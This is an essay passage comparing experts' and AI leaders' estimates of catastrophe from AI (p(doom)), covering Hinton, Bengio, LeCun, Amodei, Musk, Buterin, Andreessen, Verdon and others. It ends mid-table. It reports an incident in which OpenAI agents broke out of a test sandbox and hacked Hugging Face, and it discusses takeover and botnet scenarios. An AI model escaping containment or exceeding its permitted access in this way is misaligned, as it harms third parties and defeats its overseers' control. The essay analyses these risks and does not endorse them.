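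Hinton also disputes LeCun's low opinion of language models. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), he says the disagreement comes down to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and he thinks it does. LeCun believes a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton answers that this requirement is "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes.

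The incidents of summer 2026 did not bring the three men's views closer. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bengio took events like this as evidence that AI systems can have goals their makers never intended. Hinton called the agents' new abilities "a stark warning". LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them.

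LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but his diagnosis doesn't rebut Hinton, who also fears systems that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. It also weakens LeCun's own case, because his low figure depends on developers getting safety right, or stopping when they can't, and he thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

### What an outsider can infer

The three men are experts in making neural networks learn, which doesn't make them experts on the probability of extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people treat a senior researcher's percentage as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Hinton and LeCun both concede that such numbers are wild guesses. The three men's technical arguments still deserve attention because they know how these systems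 work.

Motives don't settle the matter either. LeCun accuses many people who work on AI safety of having "an agenda to push". He worked for Meta when he first dismissed the danger and now has his own AI company, while Bengio's non-profit benefits from public money for safety research. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned of the risks since. Each man's position fits his circumstances, but his beliefs may have shaped those circumstances as much as the other way round.

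The average of the three figures depends heavily on the method. With 50% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average is about 23%. Converting the figures to odds and taking their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) gives about 3%. If LeCun's figure were 1% instead, the ordinary average would barely change, but the geometric one would rise to 12%. The result can therefore depend on exactly how small LeCun thinks the risk is, which he has never carefully specified.

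A better test of each figure is what it implies about the people who disagree with it. If LeCun gave even a 1% chance to Bengio's 20% being right, his own figure would be at least 0.2%, twenty times his supposed ceiling of 0.01%. To stay below that ceiling, he must put the chance that Bengio is right below 1 in 2,000, which is very confident given that Bengio has the same training and evidence. Hinton's figure depends less on ruling out the opposing view. If he gave LeCun's view half the weight, his figure would still be above 25%.

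An outsider who can't judge the arguments has no good reason to be 99.99% sure that LeCun is right and that Hinton and Bengio are wrong, although one of LeCun's arguments could be correct. The outsider has no good reason to adopt Hinton's "more than 50%" either, since Hinton himself gives a figure well below that once he allows for the views of people who disagree.

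## Lab leaders' figures, from Altman to Musk

The people who run AI companies are in a different position from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun because they help create the risk they are estimating. Several still give double-digit percentages. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind admit the danger but don't give a number.

| Person | Role at the time | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
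| Dario Amodei | Anthropic chief executive | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic chief executive | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | xAI founder | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | October 2025 | None | "Big enough to take seriously" |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind chief executive | February 2024 | None | "Worth researching really carefully" |
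| Shane Legg | DeepMind co-founder | 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Benjamin Mann | Anthropic co-founder | July 2025 | 0–10% | An extremely bad outcome |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI co-founder | December 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out, no deadline |
| Emmett Shear | Twitch co-founder | 2023 | 5–50% | Doom, not defined |

### Amodei's two figures

Lists often merge Amodei's two figures into one. In 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that he saw a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. This figure covers more than AI takeover, because he was counting misuse by people, organisations and countries as well as failures of the models themselves. It could also include a catastrophe from which humanity eventually recovers.

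The 25% comes from a summit in Washington two years later. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei, asked for his p(doom), said "I really hate that term" before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The article defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei didn't say that. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes his phrase to include serious misuse of AI and threats to societal systems as well as existential risks. His two percentages add up to 100, leaving nothing for outcomes in between, so he was probably sorting all futures roughly into good and bad, and many of the bad ones may not involve extinction.

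A year later, Amodei gave no probability of catastrophe in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which sets out the dangers and the case for slowing down. His most specific warning is about a disaster far short of doom. He worries that within 6–12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

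On the day Amodei published the essay, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him what chance he gave to AI killing all humans. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he answered that he used to talk in unconditional probabilities because it was an easy way to say there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He mentioned "a 10% chance" only as an example of an answer that sounds like a roll of the dice, so it shouldn't be listed as his new estimate.

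He prefers to say that the danger is very low if the industry makes the right choices and possibly above 10% if it makes the wrong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejects comparing the risk to a dice roll with fixed odds of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) for much the same reason, though he is far more pessimistic.

Splitting the figure by path still leaves an overall risk, which depends on how likely each path is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. An overall figure of 10% then implies about a one-in-five chance that the industry takes the wrong path, and 25% implies about three in five. Amodei is unusually well placed to judge which path the industry will take, but he didn't give Cooper that probability either.

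### Musk's 10–20%

In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that there was about a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity. His figure is therefore not fully independent of Hinton's, and averaging the two partly counts Hinton's estimate twice. Musk also thought the likely good outcomes outweighed the bad ones, so people should build AI anyway.

News reports tend to give only the top of Musk's range. eWeek reports that Musk gave a 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity, while Axios more carefully writes "as high as 20%". Some lists extend the range to 30%, but neither outlet quotes him giving a figure that high. Musk may be more pessimistic than Amodei, despite Amodei's higher figure of 25%, because Musk is talking about the end of humanity and Amodei's figure covers a wider set of bad futures. If half of those futures ended in extinction, Amodei's figure for extinction would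 be 12.5%.

In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. In September 2026 he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the reply supports Amodei's argument without endorsing any specific policy. Musk didn't give an updated probability in the reply.

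### Wide ranges and refusals

Some lists record Altman's and Hassabis's answers as "above 0%", which is true but nearly useless, since a one-in-a-million risk is also above zero. Their words imply a higher risk than that. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", which few people would say of a one-in-a-million chance.

Altman and Hassabis both supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes a post in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Hassabis called pacing the right path, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Their support doesn't imply a high p(doom), since even a 1% chance of extinction would be a good reason to slow down. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying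 risk "actually pretty high", though the 10% that people sometimes attribute to him was his interviewer's figure.

Legg gave his range in 2011, in a written interview on LessWrong, though some lists date it to 2025. Asked about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI, he said that for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The figure is conditional on human-level AI. Because it predates every modern language model, it is weak evidence of what he believes now.

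Mann's range of 0–10% ends where Amodei's 2023 range begins. Amodei gave his 25% only two months after Mann spoke, so Anthropic's founders either disagree about the danger or mean different things by a bad outcome. Mann presumably didn't mean the zero literally, since he co-founded a company whose stated purpose is to make AI safe.

Mostaque had already stepped down as chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, when he posted his estimate of 50%. He described it as a coin toss over an undefined period. Shear gave his range of 5–50% in 2023, before he became a lab leader, so it belongs with the outsiders' figures. He ran OpenAI for about three days that November, after its board dismissed Altman.

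### Why build it anyway?

Amodei's main argument is that other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If careful companies refuse to build it, he writes, humanity either loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He expects large benefits, including cures for most major diseases within 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

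He also thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

If Amodei is right, his 25% doesn't measure the danger that Anthropic adds. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% with Anthropic at the front and 30% without it, building is the safer choice. But if the chance without Anthropic is 20%, because one fewer company is racing, Anthropic is making things worse. The argument depends on the difference between the two numbers, and a p(doom) is only one of them.

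Musk's argument that the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones doesn't depend on rivals. For it to hold at a 20% risk, the gain from a good outcome must be worth more than a quarter of what humanity would lose by going extinct. Even then, the argument supports building AI now only if waiting wouldn't make it much safer. But Amodei writes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, that could greatly reduce the risk.

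In his resignation post, quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Coxon objects that no other human activity is this dangerous. Saying that a rival would be worse doesn't fully answer him, because every lab can say it about the others. If they all believe it, they may all race even though each would prefer to slow down.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, attacks the race to the top in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages competitors to copy both the example and the race. If even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. This seems right for recruitment, since candidates can prefer a responsible employer that isn't in the lead, but customers may be less willing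 to choose such a company.

The strength of the argument about rivals also depends on who the rivals are. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all said they supported pacing. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to lose the West its lead. Amodei, however, told Cooper that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would make the chance of things going wrong very high.

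A formal model helps to show what would change a rival's behaviour. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute about a race between two players. Depending on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be and how sure they are that the prize exists, the model produces one of four situations:

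- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up.

The newspaper thinks Amodei's essay assumes the last situation, because he wants to restrict China's access to chips while American companies slow down. In the model, however, that situation ends when the trailing player comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. If this also holds outside the model, persuading China that the danger is real would do more than export controls, and the claim that a rival will always press ahead is too fatalistic.

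### Are the figures marketing?

The crudest version of this charge, which eWeek calls "grim marketing", is that a product seems more powerful if customers believe it might destroy the world. Other critics suspect that the labs want regulation to protect them from competitors. A milder suspicion is that Amodei wants to look like the responsible one. Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, read partly as "a positioning statement".

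Anthropic's planned share sale fits both a commercial motive and sincere concern on Amodei's part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei is "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". But someone who sincerely believes that a careful company must stay at the front will also believe that it needs money to stay there.

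The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself writes that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that everyone obeyed would keep the leading labs ahead. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under. But some of the rules Amodei proposed in November would hurt Anthropic too, since they would slow the fastest developers most. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants to let government agencies or authorised auditors block dangerous models, and to require a 60–90 day waiting period before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement.

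The dates don't fit the crude claim that lab leaders give frightening figures to advertise their products. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and neither man had a chatbot to sell at the time. Amodei also gave a figure of 25% a year before Anthropic's planned share sale but none weeks before it, when a frightening number would have been most useful as advertising. Lawyers may have told him to be careful, but that would also suggest that the company saw such numbers as a liability.

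People inside the labs have also acted as if the danger were real. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Coxon said the fear was "not a marketing stunt". If executives tone down their fears for the press, as he claims, the figures they give publicly may be lower than their actual estimates. But he named nobody, and an employee's sincerity doesn't prove the chief executive's.

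Anthropic's own sacrifices are better evidence about its leaders. La Nación reports that the company delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help research the capabilities of the next. Anthropic announced these steps itself, and good publicity before a share sale may have been worth a six-week delay, but a company that only wanted to sound worried could have done less.

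Some critics think Amodei isn't worried enough. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson titled a 2026 piece *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Talking Points Memo warns that the explanation "they're just trying to scare us" fits too neatly with what critics of the industry already believe. But it also objects, much as Gold does, that the percentages have no real basis, which would be a problem even if everyone involved were sincere.

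The figures are therefore unlikely to be pure marketing. The leaders probably believe that AI could be catastrophic, while their commercial interests influence when they say so and what they propose. Those interests may also influence the estimates. At 1%, much of Anthropic's caution would look excessive, and at 90% it would be hard to justify the company's existence. A figure of 10–25% avoids both problems, which suits someone in Amodei's position. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that Amodei has to believe good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. The estimate may still be correct, but it deserves more scrutiny because it is convenient.

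Comparing what leaders say in public and in private would be a better test. Their private figures should be higher if Coxon is right, and lower if the public ones are marketing. Emails released in a lawsuit could settle this, and an anonymous poll of senior staff by an outside organisation would help. It would also be telling if a lab stopped at its own danger threshold while a competitor was close behind. But according to The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when models warrant caution, then moved them as competition grew. That casts doubt on their promises more than on their fear, since leaders who are afraid of AI may keep building it if they are also afraid of falling behind.

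## Accelerationists who give a number and those who refuse

Very few accelerationists have published a P(doom) figure, though many people assume they all think the risk is close to zero. That belief would leave them with less to explain than lab leaders who give double-digit figures and build AI anyway. Of six people who are clearly accelerationists, only Vitalik Buterin is known to have given a number above zero. Lists put Marc Andreessen at 0%, Guillaume Verdon rejects the question, and the best-known list has no entry for the other three.

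### Who counts, and how many answer

People count as accelerationists here if they have called themselves accelerationist, e/acc or d/acc, or have written an accelerationist manifesto. Five more people are borderline because they have dropped the label or favour fast or lightly regulated AI without clearly meeting either criterion.

| Person | Why they might count | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly in** | | |
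| Vitalik Buterin | Proposed d/acc | About 10% in 2023, 12% in 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | Wrote a techno-optimist manifesto | 0%, second-hand |
| Guillaume Verdon | Co-founded e/acc | Refuses |
| @bayeslord (pseudonym) | Co-founded e/acc | No entry |
| Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator | Has used the e/acc label | No entry |
| Nick Land, philosopher | Wrote founding texts of accelerationism | No entry |
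| **Borderline** | | |
| Prakash Narayanan, commentator | Used the e/acc label, then dropped it | "Probably 0%", at most 5% |
| Richard Sutton, computer scientist | Welcomes succession by AI | 0%, second-hand |
| Martin Casado, investor | Argues against AI regulation driven by fear | No entry |
| George Hotz, programmer | Argues against restricting AI | No entry |
| Matthew Barnett, entrepreneur | Argues for faster AI | No entry |

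"No entry" means that the person is missing from both PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a copy of the best-known list as of June 2025, and a late-2026 version of that list. They may still have given a figure elsewhere. These counts are minimums, because even the later version omits Verdon and Narayanan, who both answered the question in long public interviews.

Under the strict rule, two of the six people have a figure. Adding the borderline cases makes it four of 11, which barely changes the share (from 33% to 36%) but raises the number of zeros from one to three. Buterin is the only person in either group with a clear figure above zero. If we count only figures that people gave in their own words, Buterin is the only one of the six who has one, and Buterin and Narayanan are the only two of the 11. Yann LeCun and Elon Musk could be added, but LeCun is better described as a sceptic and Musk as a lab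 leader.

The 2025 list has 33 names, but only Buterin and Andreessen meet the strict rule, so an average p(doom) for accelerationists based on this list would include only two people.

### Buterin's 12%

In November 2023 Buterin posted that his p(doom) was "around 0.1", meaning 10%, not 0.1%. The later list gives a slightly higher figure, 12%, from an August 2025 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates.

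D/acc, his defensive variant of accelerationism, is mainly about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI will let terrorists engineer a pandemic in 10 years and that good defences will take 12. Doubling the speed of everything changes this to 5 and 6 years. The period of danger shrinks from two years to one, but it starts five years sooner. If only the defences are developed twice as fast, they are ready after 6 years, 4 years before the threat arrives.

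A person can put the risk at 12%, as Buterin does, and still want some technologies to develop faster. Wanting all of them to develop faster is harder to reconcile with that figure, unless speed itself makes people safer. The figure also doesn't show whether Buterin assumes the defences will be built. If he does, he must think the risk without them is higher than 12%.

D/acc has two weaknesses. First, many advances help attackers as well as defenders. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is useful both for fixing them and for exploiting them. Second, d/acc may fail against superintelligence. Better vaccines and more secure computers would block some of the ways an AI system could take over, but a system far more intelligent than its makers might find one that nobody had thought to defend against. Buterin and Shapira were debating whether d/acc would protect humanity from such a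 system.

### Andreessen's category error

Andreessen counts as an accelerationist because he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). A month later, Lichtenberg (2023) placed him on the e/acc side of the argument over OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman.

For Andreessen's 0%, the lists cite a March 2024 New Yorker article about people who fear AI. Andreessen had come close to giving that figure himself in June 2023, when Casado, a partner at his investment firm, asked him in a recorded conversation whether AI would kill us all. The Information quotes him as replying that "AI is not going to murder every person on the planet!" Taken literally, this rules out extinction by AI but not lesser catastrophes.

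He explained his reasons that month in an essay on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argued that living things have goals because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival, and that AI has no such history. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it doesn't want anything and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

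If Andreessen is right that AI, like a toaster, remains a machine however capable it becomes, then zero is a natural answer, and no amount of progress in AI should change it. His position is therefore more rigid than LeCun's, which depends on engineers building AI carefully.

An AI system doesn't have to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't want anything the way people do, but it still chooses moves that lead to checkmate and counters its opponent's attempts to prevent it. The worry is that a much more capable system could pursue an objective in the real world with the same indifference. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far from human extinction, but it shows that software can cause harm its owners never chose.

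Andreessen's argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Some people who control AI may use it to kill, and Yoshua Bengio's 20% includes that possibility. Even if Andreessen is right about machines, his overall P(doom) could still need to be above zero.

Andreessen's demand for evidence is stronger. He asks what hypothesis the people who fear AI are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was close. He complains that they mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!" and then demand drastic restrictions. This is a fair objection to anyone who would ban something merely because it might cause harm. But it is an objection to the restrictions they want, so someone who put the risk at 1% could make it too, and a forecast of exactly zero is no easier to test than a higher one.

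Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere reformers campaigned to ban alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban. He thinks some AI safety experts are bootleggers because they earn their living from fear of AI. The same suspicion applies to him, since he runs a firm that invests in AI and would gain from lighter regulation.

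By 2026 Andreessen had influence over that regulation as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, which introduces a podcast conversation with him that June, takes it as given that AI will transform the world and moves on to who will bear the cost. According to the firm's summary in Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and policy choices. Neither description mentions a probability of catastrophe.

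### When replacement by machines doesn't count as doom

Prakash Narayanan worked in investment banking and private equity for almost 20 years before his posts about AI drew nearly 60,000 followers on X. In 2022 he put e/acc in his profile because he wanted AI to arrive sooner. He still does, but he removed the label within a year. He told Shapira that he disliked the fascists the movement attracted and its emphasis on post-humanism, the idea that something else should succeed humanity.

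He also expects AI to be extremely powerful. He thinks AI systems will be improving themselves within a year and may already be smarter than any individual human. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said he expected "way, way crazier" things to happen. His low figure rests mainly on an argument that competition and the cost of data centres will stop any one AI system from dominating the future, rather than on doubts about the technology, which partly explain LeCun's.

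Shapira's introduction gives Narayanan's p(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero". In the interview, Narayanan first said it was probably 0%, and maybe 5% on the high end. But when Shapira asked whether he completely ruled out the death of all humans, he said yes.

Yet Narayanan also sees a 5% chance that by 2050 all humans will have discarded their bodies and moved their minds to computer chips. He said that all biological creatures might die. His two answers are consistent only if people whose minds run on chips still count as human, or at least as alive. The 5% at the top of his first answer may be the same scenario, counted as doom under a stricter definition.

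So his figure is zero if doom means no people of any kind are left, and at least 5% if it means no biological humans are left. He could give either answer to a survey question about "human extinction" that didn't define the term.

Another problem with a literal zero is that no evidence can raise it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies a person's starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one in a million and sees evidence 10,000 times more likely in a world heading for doom should move to about 1%. Someone who starts at zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero. If Narayanan would reconsider after seeing an AI system come close to killing everyone, his real figure is tiny but positive.

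He defends a P(doom) of zero partly by saying that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050. Even if that's true, many of them have probably never considered the question, and not believing in doom is different from being certain it won't happen.

Richard Sutton's reported 0% raises the same issue of definition. Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The 2025 list attributes the figure to a talk he gave at the National University of Singapore, but it isn't very reliable. It also gives Bengio 50%, which was only one input to his estimate of about 20%. The later version drops Sutton.

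Richard Sutton's views on succession are much better documented than his P(doom) figure. He has argued that AI will probably succeed humanity as the most powerful form of intelligence, and that people should welcome this. His September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ended with a discussion of succession to AI. He also appears in Faggella's *Richard Sutton: Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode in a series about what a "worthy successor" to humanity would be.

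Someone who holds these views could expect machines to end up running the world and still give a p(doom) of zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is over 95%, also expects machines to take charge if people build superintelligence with current methods. Despite the gap between their numbers, they may disagree much less about who will hold power than about whether anyone will be harmed and whether the result would be bad.

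Whether succession is a catastrophe depends a lot on how it happens. If people choose to move their minds into machines over several generations, and the minds survive the move, humanity may lose nothing it values. If machines take control against people's wishes, that is an AI takeover even if everyone lives and the machines build a flourishing civilisation. Sutton and Narayanan may have quite different futures in mind, so their zeros shouldn't be treated as the same forecast. Andreessen's zero differs from both because he thinks people will stay in control.

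### Verdon's refusal

Lex Fridman asked Verdon about p(doom) on his podcast in late 2023, defining it as the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Verdon called the calculation "very sloppy" and said, "I don't have a p(doom)".

He thinks people are biased towards frightening futures because ancestors who imagined danger were more likely to survive. A fair estimate would weigh every possible future by its likelihood, but in his view anxious people consider only the futures in which everything goes wrong, then claim to have looked at a fair sample. This may be true of some, but people can also be biased towards optimism. They often ignore dangers they have never experienced, and investors and founders have reasons to imagine success.

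Verdon objects to giving a number mainly because he thinks civilisation is far too chaotic for anyone to estimate accurately how likely particular futures are. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If errors double every year, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten years, and a starting measurement a thousand times more precise would delay this by only another ten years. Verdon says that anyone who could make such estimates would be rich from trading shares.

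Chaos makes it impossible to predict exactly what will happen, but it often leaves broad probabilities intact. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day five years from now, but July will probably be warmer than January. The same is true of Verdon's own example. He was present at Google when a team ran simulations for an experiment in which a quantum computer produced strings of zeros and ones. He says even the largest supercomputer couldn't estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes. But the chance that any one digit is a 1 is about half. Human extinction is a broad outcome that many different sequences of events could produce, so it is more like the temperature in July than the weather on one day.

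The stock market comparison doesn't help him much either. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, and even someone with good probabilities may make no money on shares, because prices already reflect what other traders know.

A better version of Verdon's objection is that forecasters have centuries of past Julys to learn from but no past AI transitions. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, low or high, so anyone who accepts it can't conclude that the danger is small.

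Verdon does make forecasts, however. He says the laws of physics favour systems that grow and replicate, and that the future will therefore be "better and grander statistically". He thinks people will most likely augment themselves with AI. If civilisation is too chaotic for pessimists to forecast, it should be too chaotic for him as well. Even if growth is likely, it needn't be good for people, because a civilisation of machines could grow without them.

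He may have another reason to avoid giving a number. He thinks pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely. On that view, publishing a high p(doom) does harm even if the figure is accurate. But fear can also lead people to prevent what they fear.

#### A probability for each step

Verdon asks people who expect doom to trace the chain of events that would lead to it and give a probability for each step. He says the chain very often contains a step that is physically impossible or highly unlikely.

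Asking for a probability at each step is reasonable, and Bengio partly built his 20% estimate this way. If each of six steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is only about 26%, so a scenario can sound convincing at every step and still be unlikely overall.

But the chain gives the probability of only one route to doom. If there are ten routes, each with a 3% chance, and no two can happen together, the total is 30%. Showing that one route is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the total is low. The request is also hard to reconcile with the chaos argument. If nobody can estimate the probability of doom, it's unclear why anyone should be able to estimate the probability of each step, especially the later ones.

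#### The risk Verdon does rank

Right after refusing to give a p(doom), Verdon said one of the biggest existential risks would be the concentration of AI's power in very few hands, especially if governments and the companies that control information worked together. He said they might even convince the public that AI had never existed. He called this "the darkest timeline" and said that it has "a much higher likelihood" in his Bayesian inference than fears based on science fiction.

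That comparison puts an upper limit on the number he refuses to give. If "much higher" means at least ten times as likely, his probability that AI kills all or most humans is at most 10%, because the probability of tyranny can't be above 100%. If he put tyranny at 20%, his probability of doom in Fridman's sense would be at most 2%.

Verdon could reply that ranking two risks is easier than measuring either, just as a person can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without scales. He also says that history provides data on tyranny, since people with too much power do horrible things. Both points are fair, but they show that people can make rough judgements about civilisation's future even if it is chaotic. Others can then make rough judgements about AI takeover, with less data and wider ranges.

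Fridman asked whether an AI system could itself become the dictator. Verdon answered that putting one intelligence in charge of everything has never been the best way to run a complex system. He argued that even an AI chief executive would struggle to take in the information if all 10,000 employees of a company reported to it directly. He expects centralised AI to give way over time to many smaller systems that communicate with one another.

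This answer undermines Verdon's own fear, because if the inefficiency of central control protects people from an AI dictator, it should also protect them from human dictators who use AI. Many human dictators have held on to power despite being inefficient, and an AI system might do so too. Verdon needs another reason to think that human tyranny is much more likely than AI tyranny. His best one is probably that there have been many human tyrants and no AI ones.

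Verdon's refusal also applies only to the narrow definition in Fridman's question, which excludes the permanent dystopias that Paul Christiano counts in his 46%. If Verdon saw a 10% chance of an AI-backed tyranny that never ended, his p(doom) under Christiano's broader definition would be at least 10%, which is roughly Buterin's initial figure.

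## All the figures on one scale

The table below includes both Guillaume Verdon's refusal to give a figure and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%, along with the question each person was answering. A dash means that the speaker isn't known to have specified that item. "Second-hand" covers paraphrases and figures others have inferred from someone's views. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are grouped separately because they spoke as machine-learning scientists, though Bengio would count as a safety researcher today.

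| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Date | Own words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety researchers** | | | | | | |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | — | — | — | March 2023 | Second-hand |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | — | September 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | — | — | April 2023 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | — | September 2026 | Yes |
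| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | — | — | Someone creates superintelligence | October 2026 | Second-hand |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | — | — | — | April 2025 | Second-hand |
| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% | — | — | — | 2023 | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Human extinction | — | Someone builds superintelligence with current methods | 2023 | Second-hand |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years | — | June 2024 | Second-hand |
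| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | — | — | — | March 2024 | Yes |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | — | — | — | July 2023 | Agreed to an interviewer's range |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90%, as limits of reasonable opinion | AI takeover | — | Transformative AI comes very soon | August 2022 | Yes |
| Neel Nanda | Refuses | — | — | — | — | Second-hand |
| **AI scientists outside the camps** | | | | | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Over 50%, his own impression | Existential catastrophe | — | — | June 2024 | Yes |
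| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, allowing for others' views | Existential catastrophe | — | — | June 2024 | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | — | December 2024 | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | — | September 2026 | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | Catastrophe, including misuse | — | Counts only human-level AI that arrives by 2033 | July 2023 | Yes |
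| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | — | — | April 2024 | Second-hand |
| **Lab leaders** | | | | | | |
| Benjamin Mann | 0–10% | Extremely bad outcome | — | — | July 2025 | Second-hand |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | — | — | March 2024 | Yes, agreeing with Hinton |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | — | — | 2023 | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | — | — | September 2025 | Yes |
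| Dario Amodei | Possibly over 10% | AI kills all humans | — | The industry makes the wrong choices | September 2026 | Second-hand |
| Shane Legg | 5–50% | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI | 2011 | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | — | — | December 2024 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No number | — | — | — | October 2025 | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | No number | — | — | — | February 2024 | Yes |
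| Sundar Pichai | No number | — | — | — | June 2025 | Yes |
| **Accelerationists** | | | | | | |
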